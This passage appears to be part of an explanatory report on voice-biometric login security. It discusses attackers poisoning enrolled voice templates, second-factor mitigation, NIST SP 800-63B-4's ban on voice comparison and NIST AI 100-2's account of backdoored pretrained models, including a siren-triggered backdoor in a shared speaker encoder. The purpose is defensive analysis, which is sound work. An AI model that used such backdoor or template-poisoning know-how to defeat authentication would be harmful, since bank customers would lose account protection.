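NIST allows a system to update a user's enrolled template with recordings from later logins, because people's characteristics change. In a voice system, an attacker who got in once could add their own recording to the template this way, making their next login easier. A service could reduce this risk by updating the template only after logins confirmed by a second factor.

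### A second factor

A second factor, such as a security key or a registered phone, is the only one of these controls that helps at all three points of attack, because an attacker who has tampered with the encoder, corrupted the template or cloned the voice still needs the device. If an attack passes the voice check 90% of the time and the attacker has an independent 1% chance of controlling the device, the attacker gets past both checks 0.9% of the time. The 1% is illustrative, and none of the voice experiments measured this combination.

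A second factor doesn't prevent loss of service. If a siren activates the FAB backdoor, the voice check will still fail, and the customer will need another way in. Adding a second factor leaves the voice check's false rejection rate unchanged and also locks out customers who lose their device. Account recovery has to be as secure as login, because a bank that let callers register a new device by voice alone would remove the protection the second factor provides.

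### What official texts require

NIST's authentication guidelines, SP 800-63B-4, prohibit voice biometrics: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." They permit other biometrics only together with a physical device and require services to offer a non-biometric alternative. Their general section on biometrics explains that false match rates don't account for active impersonation and that biometric characteristics aren't secrets.

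The final text also keeps the 2023 draft's false match limit of 1 in 10,000. Systems must meet this limit for all demographic groups. The text recommends a false non-match rate below 5%.

NIST writes these guidelines for US federal agencies, so they don't bind private banks. They can still influence companies that seek certification. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against the guidelines, has published criteria for the new authentication volume, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* (2026).

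NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy and sets no requirements. It describes attackers who offer poisoned pretrained models and calls robustness against such attacks "a critical open problem". Its audio example of a backdoor is an unnoticeable sound added to live speech.

Neither the biometric rules in SP 800-63B-4 nor the sections of AI 100-2 on poisoning and supply chains mention shared speaker encoders by name. The biometric rules recommend comparison on the customer's device because central systems are open to larger attacks, but this would not remove a flaw in an encoder installed on every device. AI 100-2's advice to treat models as untrusted components and limit the harm their outputs can cause is more relevant to a bank that still uses voice. For example, the bank could let a voice match give access to an account balance but require a second factor for a payment.
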